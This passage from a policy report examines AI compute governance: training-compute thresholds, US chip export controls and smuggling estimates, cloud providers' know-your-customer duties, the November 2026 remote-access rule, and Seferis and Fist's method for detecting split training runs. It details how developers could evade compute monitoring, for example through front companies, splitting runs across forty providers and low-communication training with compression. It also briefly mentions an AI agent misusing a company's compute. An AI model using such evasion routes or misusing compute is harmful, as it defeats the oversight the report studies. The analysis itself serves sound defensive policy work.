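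A threshold could instead apply to a company's total compute, which is harder to disguise. At 40% utilisation, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under two days, so a threshold on single runs captures only a tiny part of the computing capacity of a company that size. A rule based on all its chips would cover experiments, reinforcement learning and inference, and nobody would have to decide which model each FLOP belonged to.

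Such a rule would identify the companies that need close supervision, but officials would still have to find the dangerous projects inside them. It would also miss a small group that downloads or steals a powerful model and runs it on a few dozen rented chips.

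## What do controls on chip exports achieve?

Export controls limit who can buy chips, whereas thresholds apply to companies that already have compute. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and China now has far less compute than the US. But smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China, and the rules place few limits on what a lawful owner can train.

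### How a licence works

A company that wants to export a restricted chip has to apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the chip's specifications, its destination, and who will receive and use it. BIS can approve the sale, refuse it, or attach conditions. A company that ships chips without a required licence can be fined and lose its right to export, and the people responsible can go to prison.

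Many AI chips never enter the United States. For example, TSMC might make an Nvidia chip in Taiwan, and a data centre in Malaysia might buy the finished server. US law covers that chip through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. The law can also require a licence after the first sale, whether the chip is sent to another foreign country (a "reexport") or given to a new user in the same country (an "in-country transfer").

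Since November 2023, whether a restricted chip needs an export licence has depended on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chip is delivered. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a licence is required if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company therefore can't lawfully avoid the requirement by ordering through a Malaysian subsidiary.

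A restricted buyer could obtain chips through a company that appeared to be independent. Until November 2026, a sale to a non-Chinese company in Malaysia generally needed no licence unless the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the chips were going on to a restricted buyer. No official reviewed these unlicensed orders, so a smuggler's front company had to convince only the seller.

### Total processing performance

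US rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number in a calculation. Chips perform shorter operations faster, and multiplying by the bit length puts operations of different lengths on the same scale. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's leading chip for 2026, performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 8,000. With 4-bit operations it performs 2,000 trillion per second, which also gives 8,000. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 15,800.

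Since October 2023, the main limit has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers and gave it a TPP of about 2,400. But TPP doesn't measure memory, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls critical to a chip's performance. A chip producing text spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory, and the H20 reads its memory faster than an H100 does. The H20's TPP therefore understates its value for inference.

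### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 controls restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened them a year later, it said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule again (Cleary Gottlieb, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025) and added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

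The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader. It would have required licences to export certain model weights and to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with easier terms on chips for some countries. Companies and countries that accepted safety and security measures could have obtained large clusters, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Industry and US allies objected. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

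That decision caused confusion about older requirements that the rule had incorporated. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that Chinese AI companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. BIS responded with guidance stating that the 2023 requirement, which is based on where a company is headquartered, had applied all along.

US policy on direct sales to China also changed several times. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20, but it lifted the restriction in July. China then restricted H20 imports. On December 8, 2025, the administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200. This was the most powerful AI chip the US had ever approved for export to China, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so it has roughly twice the TPP of the Ascend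 950DT.

In January, rules in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for such sales. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the amount shipped to US customers, and exports can't divert factory capacity from US orders. For example, if Nvidia shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Those chips would provide more than half as much compute as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

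The latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also restricted the supply of chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

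Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The main exception is for buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter reports the transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up somewhere else.

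The rule also requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. They have fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer is unapproved and comes from a restricted country. This addresses the problem TSMC had in 2024, when one of its chips turned up in a Huawei product.

### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China. The Chinese figure includes chips made in China. The estimate relies mainly on customs records, which are useful because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the US share of new compute was even higher in the first half of 2026, at 78%. China had about 18% of the chips by number, but they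 were slower on average.

These figures fit the controls' purpose, but they don't prove that the controls caused the gap. American companies also have more money to spend. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls.

Prices on China's grey market are better evidence that the controls matter. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal within China, and brokers there can charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One reported deal for about 2,000 chips came to $103 million, roughly double their original price. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if they could easily get the same chips legally.

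Large data centres also show the difference. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. It estimates from the number and size of the cooling units that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment. Three of the buildings appeared to be operating. The paper then estimates which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for installation.

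The researchers calculated that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones were in use at Horinger, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The estimate depends heavily on what is inside buildings the researchers could see only from above, but even the top of the range is about an eighth of Colossus 2. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

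A site can be small by American standards and still train a powerful model. At 40% utilisation, 81,000 H100s could complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run described earlier in about 36 days. Huawei's less mature software would probably make the run slower, but the site could still complete it. The controls seem to have done more to limit how many such runs Chinese companies can do, and how many users they can serve, than to prevent them from doing one at all.

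### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock those sellers described implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that the information was patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated total smuggling in two ways. In the first, Epoch AI added up the missing or diverted chips reported in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It lowered this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

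The second estimate, 700,000, came from multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Combining the two estimates produced a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. The table compares this with earlier estimates, including one by ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria. All figures are in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
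|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Zakaria | Used the CNAS estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates aren't independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed some of CNAS's assumptions about sellers. Two cases also make up nearly 90% of the diverted compute in Epoch AI's list of allegations.

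In the larger case, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that was passing them on to China. The indictment alleges that most were diverted there, but specifically traces only $510 million worth. In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, of which Nvidia's inspections accounted for about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but the shortfall alone doesn't show that. Some much smaller cases have produced firmer evidence, including a plea deal over 1,776 H100s.

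Trade statistics also suggest that chips are being smuggled to China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Countries sometimes classify the same shipment differently, which may explain some of the gap. But *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also identifies shipping through Southeast Asia as one of three routes for getting chips into China, based on Chinese government records, trade data and company records. Another is purchases by universities.

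This is strong evidence of large-scale smuggling, but it only weakly supports any particular total. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, smuggling gave China a useful extra supply of compute, and at the high end it gave China more than it obtained legally.

### Huang's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time on December 3, 2026, that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the Senate Banking Committee. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

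Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026). Senators from both parties were unconvinced. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes a statement by Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accusing him of repeatedly lying to justify sales to China.

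Huang's two main claims can both be true. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, who sell to cloud companies and other buyers, so someone later in the chain could deceive Nvidia even if it followed the rules. But Nvidia earns money from a chip whether or not its final owner is allowed to have it, so its assurances about its own checks need outside confirmation. The admission settles whether smuggling happens, at least as far as Nvidia is concerned, but it doesn't improve estimates of how many chips are smuggled.

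### Do the controls help Huawei?

Critics argue that the controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips, and that these purchases fund the development of a rival industry. Good evidence supports the first claim. Chinese-made chips had passed half of the country's market by July 2026 (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes Huawei's rise to the top of the Chinese market to a pause in Nvidia's exports after the US restricted the H20.

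Huawei struggles to produce enough AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much compute. It shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*), so for now it isn't taking many foreign customers from Nvidia.

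Memory is the main bottleneck for Huawei's chip production. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips will use slower memory and about a third will use high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled from abroad. It assumes that the stockpile will run out this year. Only about 240,000 chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on that memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

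SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about the supply of processors themselves. It calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But Huawei would still need memory to turn each die into a finished chip. More smuggled memory would help, but Epoch AI estimates that even ten times China's expected domestic supply in 2028 would bring Huawei to only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

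Controls on chips should therefore be judged separately from controls on the equipment and memory needed to make them. Selling H200s to China might reduce demand for Huawei's chips, which was part of the administration's reasoning. But China restricted imports of the H20 after the US allowed them, which suggests that its government wants a domestic industry even when American chips are available. Controls on equipment and memory directly limit how quickly that industry can grow, so critics could be right about chip controls and still have little reason to oppose these.

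The longer-term effect is less certain. Epoch AI expects China's memory production to improve considerably by 2030, but it thinks Huawei's chips will still be three to four years behind Nvidia's. Both forecasts are uncertain, partly because the industry has a strong incentive to hide its progress.

### Learning from stronger models

A company with too few chips can also benefit somewhat from another company's chips by distilling a stronger model, which means training its own model on the stronger one's outputs. Export licences don't cover outputs bought through an ordinary account. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the outputs of leading US models as one of three American resources that Chinese AI companies have relied on, along with smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

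The final step can take little compute. If a developer already has a model like Beam and collects a billion tokens of answers from a stronger one, training on them once takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 100 hours on a single H100 at 40% utilisation. Beam's first phase of training took nearly 24,000 times as much. A billion tokens won't transfer everything the stronger model can do, but this difference in compute shows why a lead in chips doesn't guarantee an equal lead in abilities.

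Supporters of export controls reply that distillation requires a good model to start with, and that training one still takes a lot of compute. They also argue that distillation depends on continued access to the stronger model, whose owner can close suspicious accounts, and that a developer that mostly copies others will tend to reach new abilities after them. Finally, distillation doesn't provide the chips needed to run a model for millions of people or thousands of agents.

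The last reply is probably the strongest. Distillation makes export controls less effective at keeping a particular ability from China, especially once an American company sells access to a model that has it, but it does much less to undermine their limits on how widely China can use that ability.

### Enforcing the rules

Enforcement is difficult because a small agency has to follow chips through many countries and companies. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the November rule doesn't give the evidence against each of the five countries or show how much of the problem new licences would solve. Processing more licence applications could take staff away from investigations.

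Investigations are also slow. In the Supermicro case, BIS put a hold on shipments to the front company long before prosecutors made the allegations public. By then the employees had allegedly moved billions of dollars of equipment.

But officials can have an effect without watching every chip. If the allegations are correct, a few large operations account for most known smuggling, and catching one can reveal years of earlier shipments. Licences also move some of the work to exporters, who have to ask about a buyer before the sale. Under the November rule, Megaspeed would need a licence to import another shipment of advanced chips into Singapore or Malaysia, so officials could ask about the missing GPUs before approving it. Inspectors could also visit fewer sites if chips reported their location.

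The exclusion for US-headquartered buyers saves officials time, since large American cloud companies would otherwise file many of the applications. It also relies on those companies' own controls over their staff. The Supermicro case gives officials a reason to check exporters' reports rather than just collect them.

The new requirements are only weeks old, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work. They close an obvious gap, because a front company in one of the five countries now has to satisfy an official as well as a salesperson. Smugglers may respond by moving to a country that isn't on the list. BIS can add countries, but it will usually learn which ones to add only after some chips have been smuggled through them.

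### Which projects a licence can stop

Export controls work best against a barred company or state that needs a very large number of chips. Such a buyer has to pay more, use intermediaries and risk losing shipments, and it can't easily order the newest servers directly from the maker. Across a country, these obstacles lead to fewer and slower training runs.

Export controls are much less reliable at stopping one determined project. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is about 23 times the 29,000 H100s in the example of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and its low estimate is ten times what that run uses. Many of the smuggled chips are probably scattered among buyers who got a few dozen or a few hundred each, and one large run needs thousands connected together. But a state could buy up the supply, or use domestic chips as Huawei has at Horinger. A project that needs only a few dozen chips would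 be even harder to stop.

The controls do almost nothing to stop an employee or AI agent from misusing a company's own compute. Suppose BIS lets a company install 10,000 GPUs in Malaysia. Officials can check the company's owners, the address and the intended users. If an engineer later uses 500 of the GPUs for a secret training run, those GPUs stay in the same building under the same owner, and the engineer hasn't exported anything.

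Export controls also do little to stop a dangerous project that a company's own leaders approve. US rules forbid some uses, such as helping a foreign military or developing weapons of mass destruction, and a licence can include other conditions. Otherwise, an authorised owner can train almost any model without showing officials the data or the safety tests. American companies that use chips at home don't need an export licence, and most of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

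A government could attach safety conditions to more licences. The AI Diffusion Rule would have moved towards this by offering easier access to buyers who accepted certain safeguards. But officials decide whether to allow an export before the chips arrive, so they would still need another way to find out what the owner runs on them.

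## What can cloud providers and data centres see and refuse?

The company that operates a data centre is usually the outsider best placed to notice how people use the chips there. A cloud provider knows who pays for its chips, how many each customer has and how busy those chips are. It can use this to estimate the size of a job and often to guess whether the job is training, but it can't tell what the model is learning. It can also close a customer's account. Since November 2026 the United States has tried to use the operators' position against Chinese companies by restricting the supply of chips to overseas data centres that rent those companies large amounts of compute.

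### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments use compute providers as intermediaries, much as they already use banks and airlines. Banks have to check who their customers are, keep records and act against illicit payments. Airlines have to verify passengers' identities and sometimes deny boarding. Cloud companies already have some similar duties, such as reporting images of child sexual abuse.

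The proposal gives providers four roles. As securers, they would protect models and data centres from theft and attack. As record keepers, they would record how much compute each customer uses, so that investigators could later trace an incident to a real person. As verifiers, they would check what customers tell the government, for example whether a training run was below a legal threshold. In some cases they would be enforcers, refusing compute to a customer who lacked a required licence or shutting down a system that was spreading like a computer worm.

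Record keeping requires little from a provider beyond what it already does for billing. Enforcement is much harder without legal backing, because a provider that cuts off a paying customer on suspicion may be breaking a contract. Heim and colleagues therefore argue for legal duties. Their proposal covers companies that rent out hardware for customers to use as they like, but not services that sell access to a ready-made model.

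### What a provider can see

A provider can learn a good deal without opening a customer's files:

| What the provider can see | What it can infer | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Who the customer is | A front company or a stolen account |
| Number and type of chips, length of the rental | The most compute the job could have used | Chips that sat idle |
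| How busy the chips and their memory are | The compute the job really used | Pointless calculations added as a disguise |
| Traffic between the servers | Whether they are working on one large job | Scientific simulations, which can look similar |
| Traffic to and from the internet | Whether a model is serving users | Fake traffic, or agents that use the internet while they train |
| Electricity use | Roughly how hard the servers are working | Most kinds of heavy computing |

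Suppose a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days. At peak speed, the chips could perform at most about 10²⁵ FLOP. If activity readings show 40% utilisation, the job used about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the servers also exchanged a lot of data with each other and almost none with the internet, the customer was probably training a model. The provider could report all of this to an official without knowing anything about the model except roughly how much compute it used.

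Reinforcement learning has made internet traffic a less reliable sign that a job is serving customers. Most of the chips in a reinforcement learning job are running the model, as they were for Beam, which looks like inference. If the model is also learning to use online tools, the job will send and receive internet traffic even without customers.

According to Heim and colleagues, a provider can't confirm what kind of data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. A run that teaches a model to fix software flaws could therefore look the same to the provider as one that teaches it to exploit them. Hardware might eventually let customers prove such details without revealing the rest of their code and data.

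How much a provider sees also depends on what it sells. A cloud company that runs the scheduler can see each job. If it rents out whole servers and lets customers install their own software, it may see only which machines are busy. A landlord who leases out floor space may know little more than power use and total network traffic. A cluster of 760 H100s draws about one megawatt before cooling, which a landlord would notice but have no particular reason to question.

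### Know-your-customer rules

A know-your-customer duty requires a provider to establish who is renting its compute. Opening an ordinary account proves much less, because a valid payment card shows only that somebody will pay, and the name on it may belong to an intermediary. To check thoroughly, a provider would find out who owns the customer, and would check again when a customer with a small account suddenly requests thousands of chips.

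The US government tried to introduce such checks in 2024. The October 2023 executive order behind the 10²⁶ threshold also called for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a highly capable model. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but hadn't finalized them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. That removed the basis for the reports on AI training, but the identity checks also rested on a January 2021 order about foreign hackers who used American servers.

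The proposal covered only foreign customers, which left a large gap even as written. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to also keep records on domestic customers who used compute on the scale of frontier developers. Otherwise the government would learn about dangerous projects only when they were run from abroad.

The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The bill would let the government control remote access to a chip as it already controls exports of the chip itself.

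Some know-your-customer duties now apply through chip export rules. Under the January 2026 rule that allowed sales of H200s to China, buyers are expected to vet their own customers. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the aim is to stop unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, particularly users on US prohibited lists or with ties to foreign militaries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), licence applicants must also list remote users who are, or whose owners are, in China, Russia and several other places.

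The EU, California and New York laws with compute thresholds put their obligations on developers and don't make cloud providers check who is training a model. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a model the bill covered, and to be able to shut down that customer's work. California's SB 53 left these requirements out. China has long required internet companies to register users under their real names, so a provider knows who its customer is but little about what the customer is running.

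None of these American rules obliges a provider in the United States to ask an American customer what 5,000 rented chips are for.

### How the remote-access rule works

For years the US restricted who could buy advanced chips abroad but not who could rent them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to January 2009, when BIS advised that supplying computing power through the cloud wasn't subject to export rules. BIS repeated the advice in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could therefore rent one in a third country. BIS's new rule contains claims about whether some of these past arrangements were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable".

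Section 744.24 of the export regulations, in force since November 19, 2026, controls the supply of chips rather than treating their rental as an export. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the exporter has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance, added up across all the chips involved) to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials decide each application on its merits.

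Suppose an American supplier sells 10,000 H100s to a data centre in Norway, which plans to rent 2,000 of them to a firm in Dublin. If the firm's ultimate parent is in Beijing, the supplier needs a licence, even though Norway is a friendly country and the firm is registered in Ireland.

In US export law, **knowledge** includes being aware that something is highly likely, so a supplier can't escape liability by ignoring obvious signs. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect owners. In practice, this is a know-your-customer duty for much of the world's cloud industry. It will still be hard to prove what a supplier knew about a customer two or three steps down the chain.

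**Changes of use.** A data centre might buy chips for European customers and start renting them to a Chinese company two years later. If the new rental takes the data centre over the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they played no part in the original export. The rule also covers chips built into a foreign-made server.

**Linked data centres.** The rule adds up the compute at data centres that work as a single system, sharing resources, balancing work and copying data between them, so an operator can't stay under the limit just by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute they rent to Chinese customers from the rest. Some operators may find it easier to unlink their sites than to apply for a licence.

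Data centres that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That threat will matter much more to a provider that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips than to one that is content to rent out the chips it has.

**Exceptions.** Commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts or products people see on social media and shopping sites, don't need a licence because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But a provider can't tell from chip counts and bills whether a customer is training a recommender or a language model, and the two can run on the same servers. The provider will have to trust the customer's description or look more closely at the work. Some shipments already on their way also get a short grace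 period.

The rule's better-known exemption, for American companies that file monthly reports, applies only to its separate licence requirement for five countries. A US cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia can use that exemption to import chips, but it still needs a licence if it will rent more than the limit to Chinese customers.

Section 744.24 applies to exports and to transfers abroad, so it doesn't reach a Chinese company that rents chips over the internet from a data centre inside the United States. A law on remote access, like the bill the House passed, could cover that customer.

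It is too early to know how firmly BIS will apply the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, an arrangement one expert considered unheard of. The US has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Singapore's government said it did "not condone" companies using their links to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, but was asking local companies how the rule would affect them.

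### What 12 million TPP allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equal to some 760 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. They would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Completing it in a hundred days would take 29,000 H100s, about 38 times the limit of 760.

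The two kinds of threshold measure different things, though. The EU counts the total number of operations, however long they take. TPP measures speed, so the American limit ignores how long a customer keeps the chips:

| Rental | Total TPP | FLOP at 40% utilisation | Over the US limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s for one day | 79 million | 1.7 × 10²³ | Yes |
| 760 H100s for one year | 12 million | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | At the limit |
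| 700 H100s for three years | 11 million | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | No |

A limit on speed is easier to apply before a chip leaves the factory, since an exporter can count chips but can't know how long somebody will use them. It also suits an industry where a model that takes three years to train will probably be out of date when it is finished. But a patient customer can still do a lot within such a limit. Beam's first phase of training would take about four months on 760 H100s at 40% utilisation. The same chips could run about a hundred copies of the finished model, at seven chips each. They could train a model like Beam on a billion tokens of answers from a stronger one in about eight minutes.

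The limit is therefore a reasonable way to keep barred companies from renting enough chips for the largest training runs, but it does little to prevent distillation or other improvements to an existing model that need little compute.

A company could also try to combine many small rentals. Forty unrelated providers could each rent it 725 H100s, slightly below the limit, for a total of 29,000. Their data centres wouldn't normally count as linked, though BIS might argue that a shared training run links them. Each provider would see one medium-sized customer, and nobody would see the whole run unless the providers compared their records.

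### Detecting a split training run

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to compare them. They borrow the term "structuring" from banking, where it means splitting a large payment to keep each part below the amount that a bank must report. A developer could split a compute job in the same way, running the parts one after another or side by side under different accounts. It could also disguise training as another workload, such as a weather simulation.

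Seferis and Fist's method begins by roughly sorting jobs. A provider asks the customer what each job is for and measures its total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers. If the customer declares the job as training, or all three measurements are above set limits, the software labels it "training". If only one or two measurements are above their limits, the software labels it "potentially training". The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold, because the aim is to find jobs that are pieces of a larger run. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴.

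The software then adds up the compute of a customer's suspicious jobs that ran one after another, or that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If a combination reaches the legal threshold, or is fast enough to reach it within about three years, the customer goes on a list for inspection. For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, that speed would be about 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation.

This should work well against jobs that run in sequence. If a developer used 29,000 H100s for five days at a time under twenty different names, each job would still be about eleven times too fast. Disguising the training with fake activity wouldn't help much either, because the real training would still have to run, and the fake activity could only add to the job's compute and traffic.

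Jobs that run side by side are harder to catch. In the example with forty providers, each job would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a hundred days, enough to count as "potentially training". But none would be large or fast enough for inspection, and the software adds up each customer's jobs separately. If the developer used forty front companies, somebody would first have to discover that they were connected. The method therefore depends heavily on good know-your-customer checks.

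Data traffic between the sites might reveal the connection. Suppose the sites train a model with 100 billion parameters for 100,000 steps over the hundred days, storing each parameter in two bytes. With ordinary methods, each site would send about 200 gigabytes after every step, or 20 million gigabytes over the whole run. If the sites combine their changes to the model only once every 500 steps, as DiLoCo allows, each sends 40,000 gigabytes. That averages less than 5 megabytes a second, which a good home internet connection could carry.

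Seferis and Fist would set the traffic limit a few orders of magnitude below the ordinary amount. The split run in this example would exceed a limit of one thousandth of that amount, or 20,000 gigabytes. But if the developer also compressed each number from 16 bits to 4, each site would send 10,000 gigabytes and stay below the limit. Regular bursts of traffic might still look suspicious, since a training job normally doesn't need to send data outside, but a careful developer could spread the transfers out or make them resemble backups.

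Seferis and Fist recognise that training with almost no communication would defeat their method. They considered such training unlikely at the frontier, partly because the experiments they cite used models of up to a billion parameters on four servers. The training of Covenant-72B has since shown that the technique works at a larger scale than those experiments suggested, though still far below the frontier.

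The method also rests on conditions that don't fully exist yet:

- Fewer than ten providers can support a frontier training run.
- All of them record the necessary measurements and know who their customers are.
- They share reports on large jobs with each other or with a regulator, across borders.
- The developer wants the model within about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist say that providers already collect most of the data, and that the main obstacle to sharing it is political. They argue that detection is feasible but give no results from a real cloud, so it is unknown how many innocent customers their method would flag. They prefer too many inspections to too few, and assume that the burden is bearable because so few companies can train frontier models. But the method's first step would also flag large inference services, which have grown enormously. At 40% utilisation, the AI chips sold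 worldwide by the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁴ FLOP about every two minutes.

The list for inspection would probably always include every leading AI company. That isn't much of a problem, because officials already know about those companies. The method would be most valuable if it identified a company they didn't know about.

### Privacy, trade secrets and money

Monitoring chip counts and traffic is much less intrusive than reading a customer's files, but the records can still reveal valuable secrets, such as when a company started training its next big model, how large the model is and whether the run had to stop. Many AI developers rent computing power from a competitor, as Anthropic does from Google. If providers exchanged reports, a developer's plans could reach several rivals at once.

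Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with code numbers. That would protect a hospital or a university fairly well but do little for a frontier developer, since anyone in the industry could guess who was running a job on 29,000 chips. Sending the reports only to a regulator would be safer, as long as the regulator could keep them secure.

Heim and colleagues warn that oversight through American providers could make it harder for those providers to sell to foreign governments, which may not want the US to know what they are computing. Developers could also move to providers elsewhere if only one country imposed the checks. Heim and colleagues therefore consider international adoption essential. They expect the effect on competition to be small, because the duties would apply only to large providers and to customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

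Commercial incentives are probably a bigger obstacle to refusal than privacy is. A provider earns money for every hour a customer uses its chips, and earns nothing extra by finding a reason to cut that customer off. A very large customer also has bargaining power. If Google cut off Anthropic, it would break a huge contract and have to find another use for the chips.

A legal duty would change these incentives, since a provider could tell a customer that it had no choice. The remote-access rule changes them by putting a provider's own chip supply at risk. For domestic customers, a law could protect providers that suspended a job in good faith and fine those that ignored clear warnings. Without such protection, providers will refuse service mostly for non-payment.

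### When the provider is also the developer

Google owns the data centres that Google DeepMind uses, so DeepMind has no independent cloud provider to monitor it. Meta also runs its own data centres, and the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute all develop AI models. A rule that covered only chips rented to outside customers would miss much of their own AI development.

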